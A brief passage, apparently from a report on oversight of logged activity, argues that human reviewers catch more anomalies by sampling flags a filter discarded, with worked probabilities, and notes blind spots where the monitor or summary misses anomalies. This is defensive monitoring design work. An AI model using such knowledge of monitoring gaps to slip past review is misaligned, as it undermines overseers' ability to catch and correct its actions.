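Reviewers could find more anomalies in the same time by also sampling the flags that the filter discarded. In the earlier example, the filter discards about 191 flags, about one of which is a real anomaly. A reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 26% chance of seeing any particular anomaly that the filter discarded, compared with 0.5% for reading 50 of the 10,000 records. Sampling these flags would not recover anomalies that the monitor did not flag or the summary left out, so reviewers would still need to spend some time on randomly chosen raw logs.
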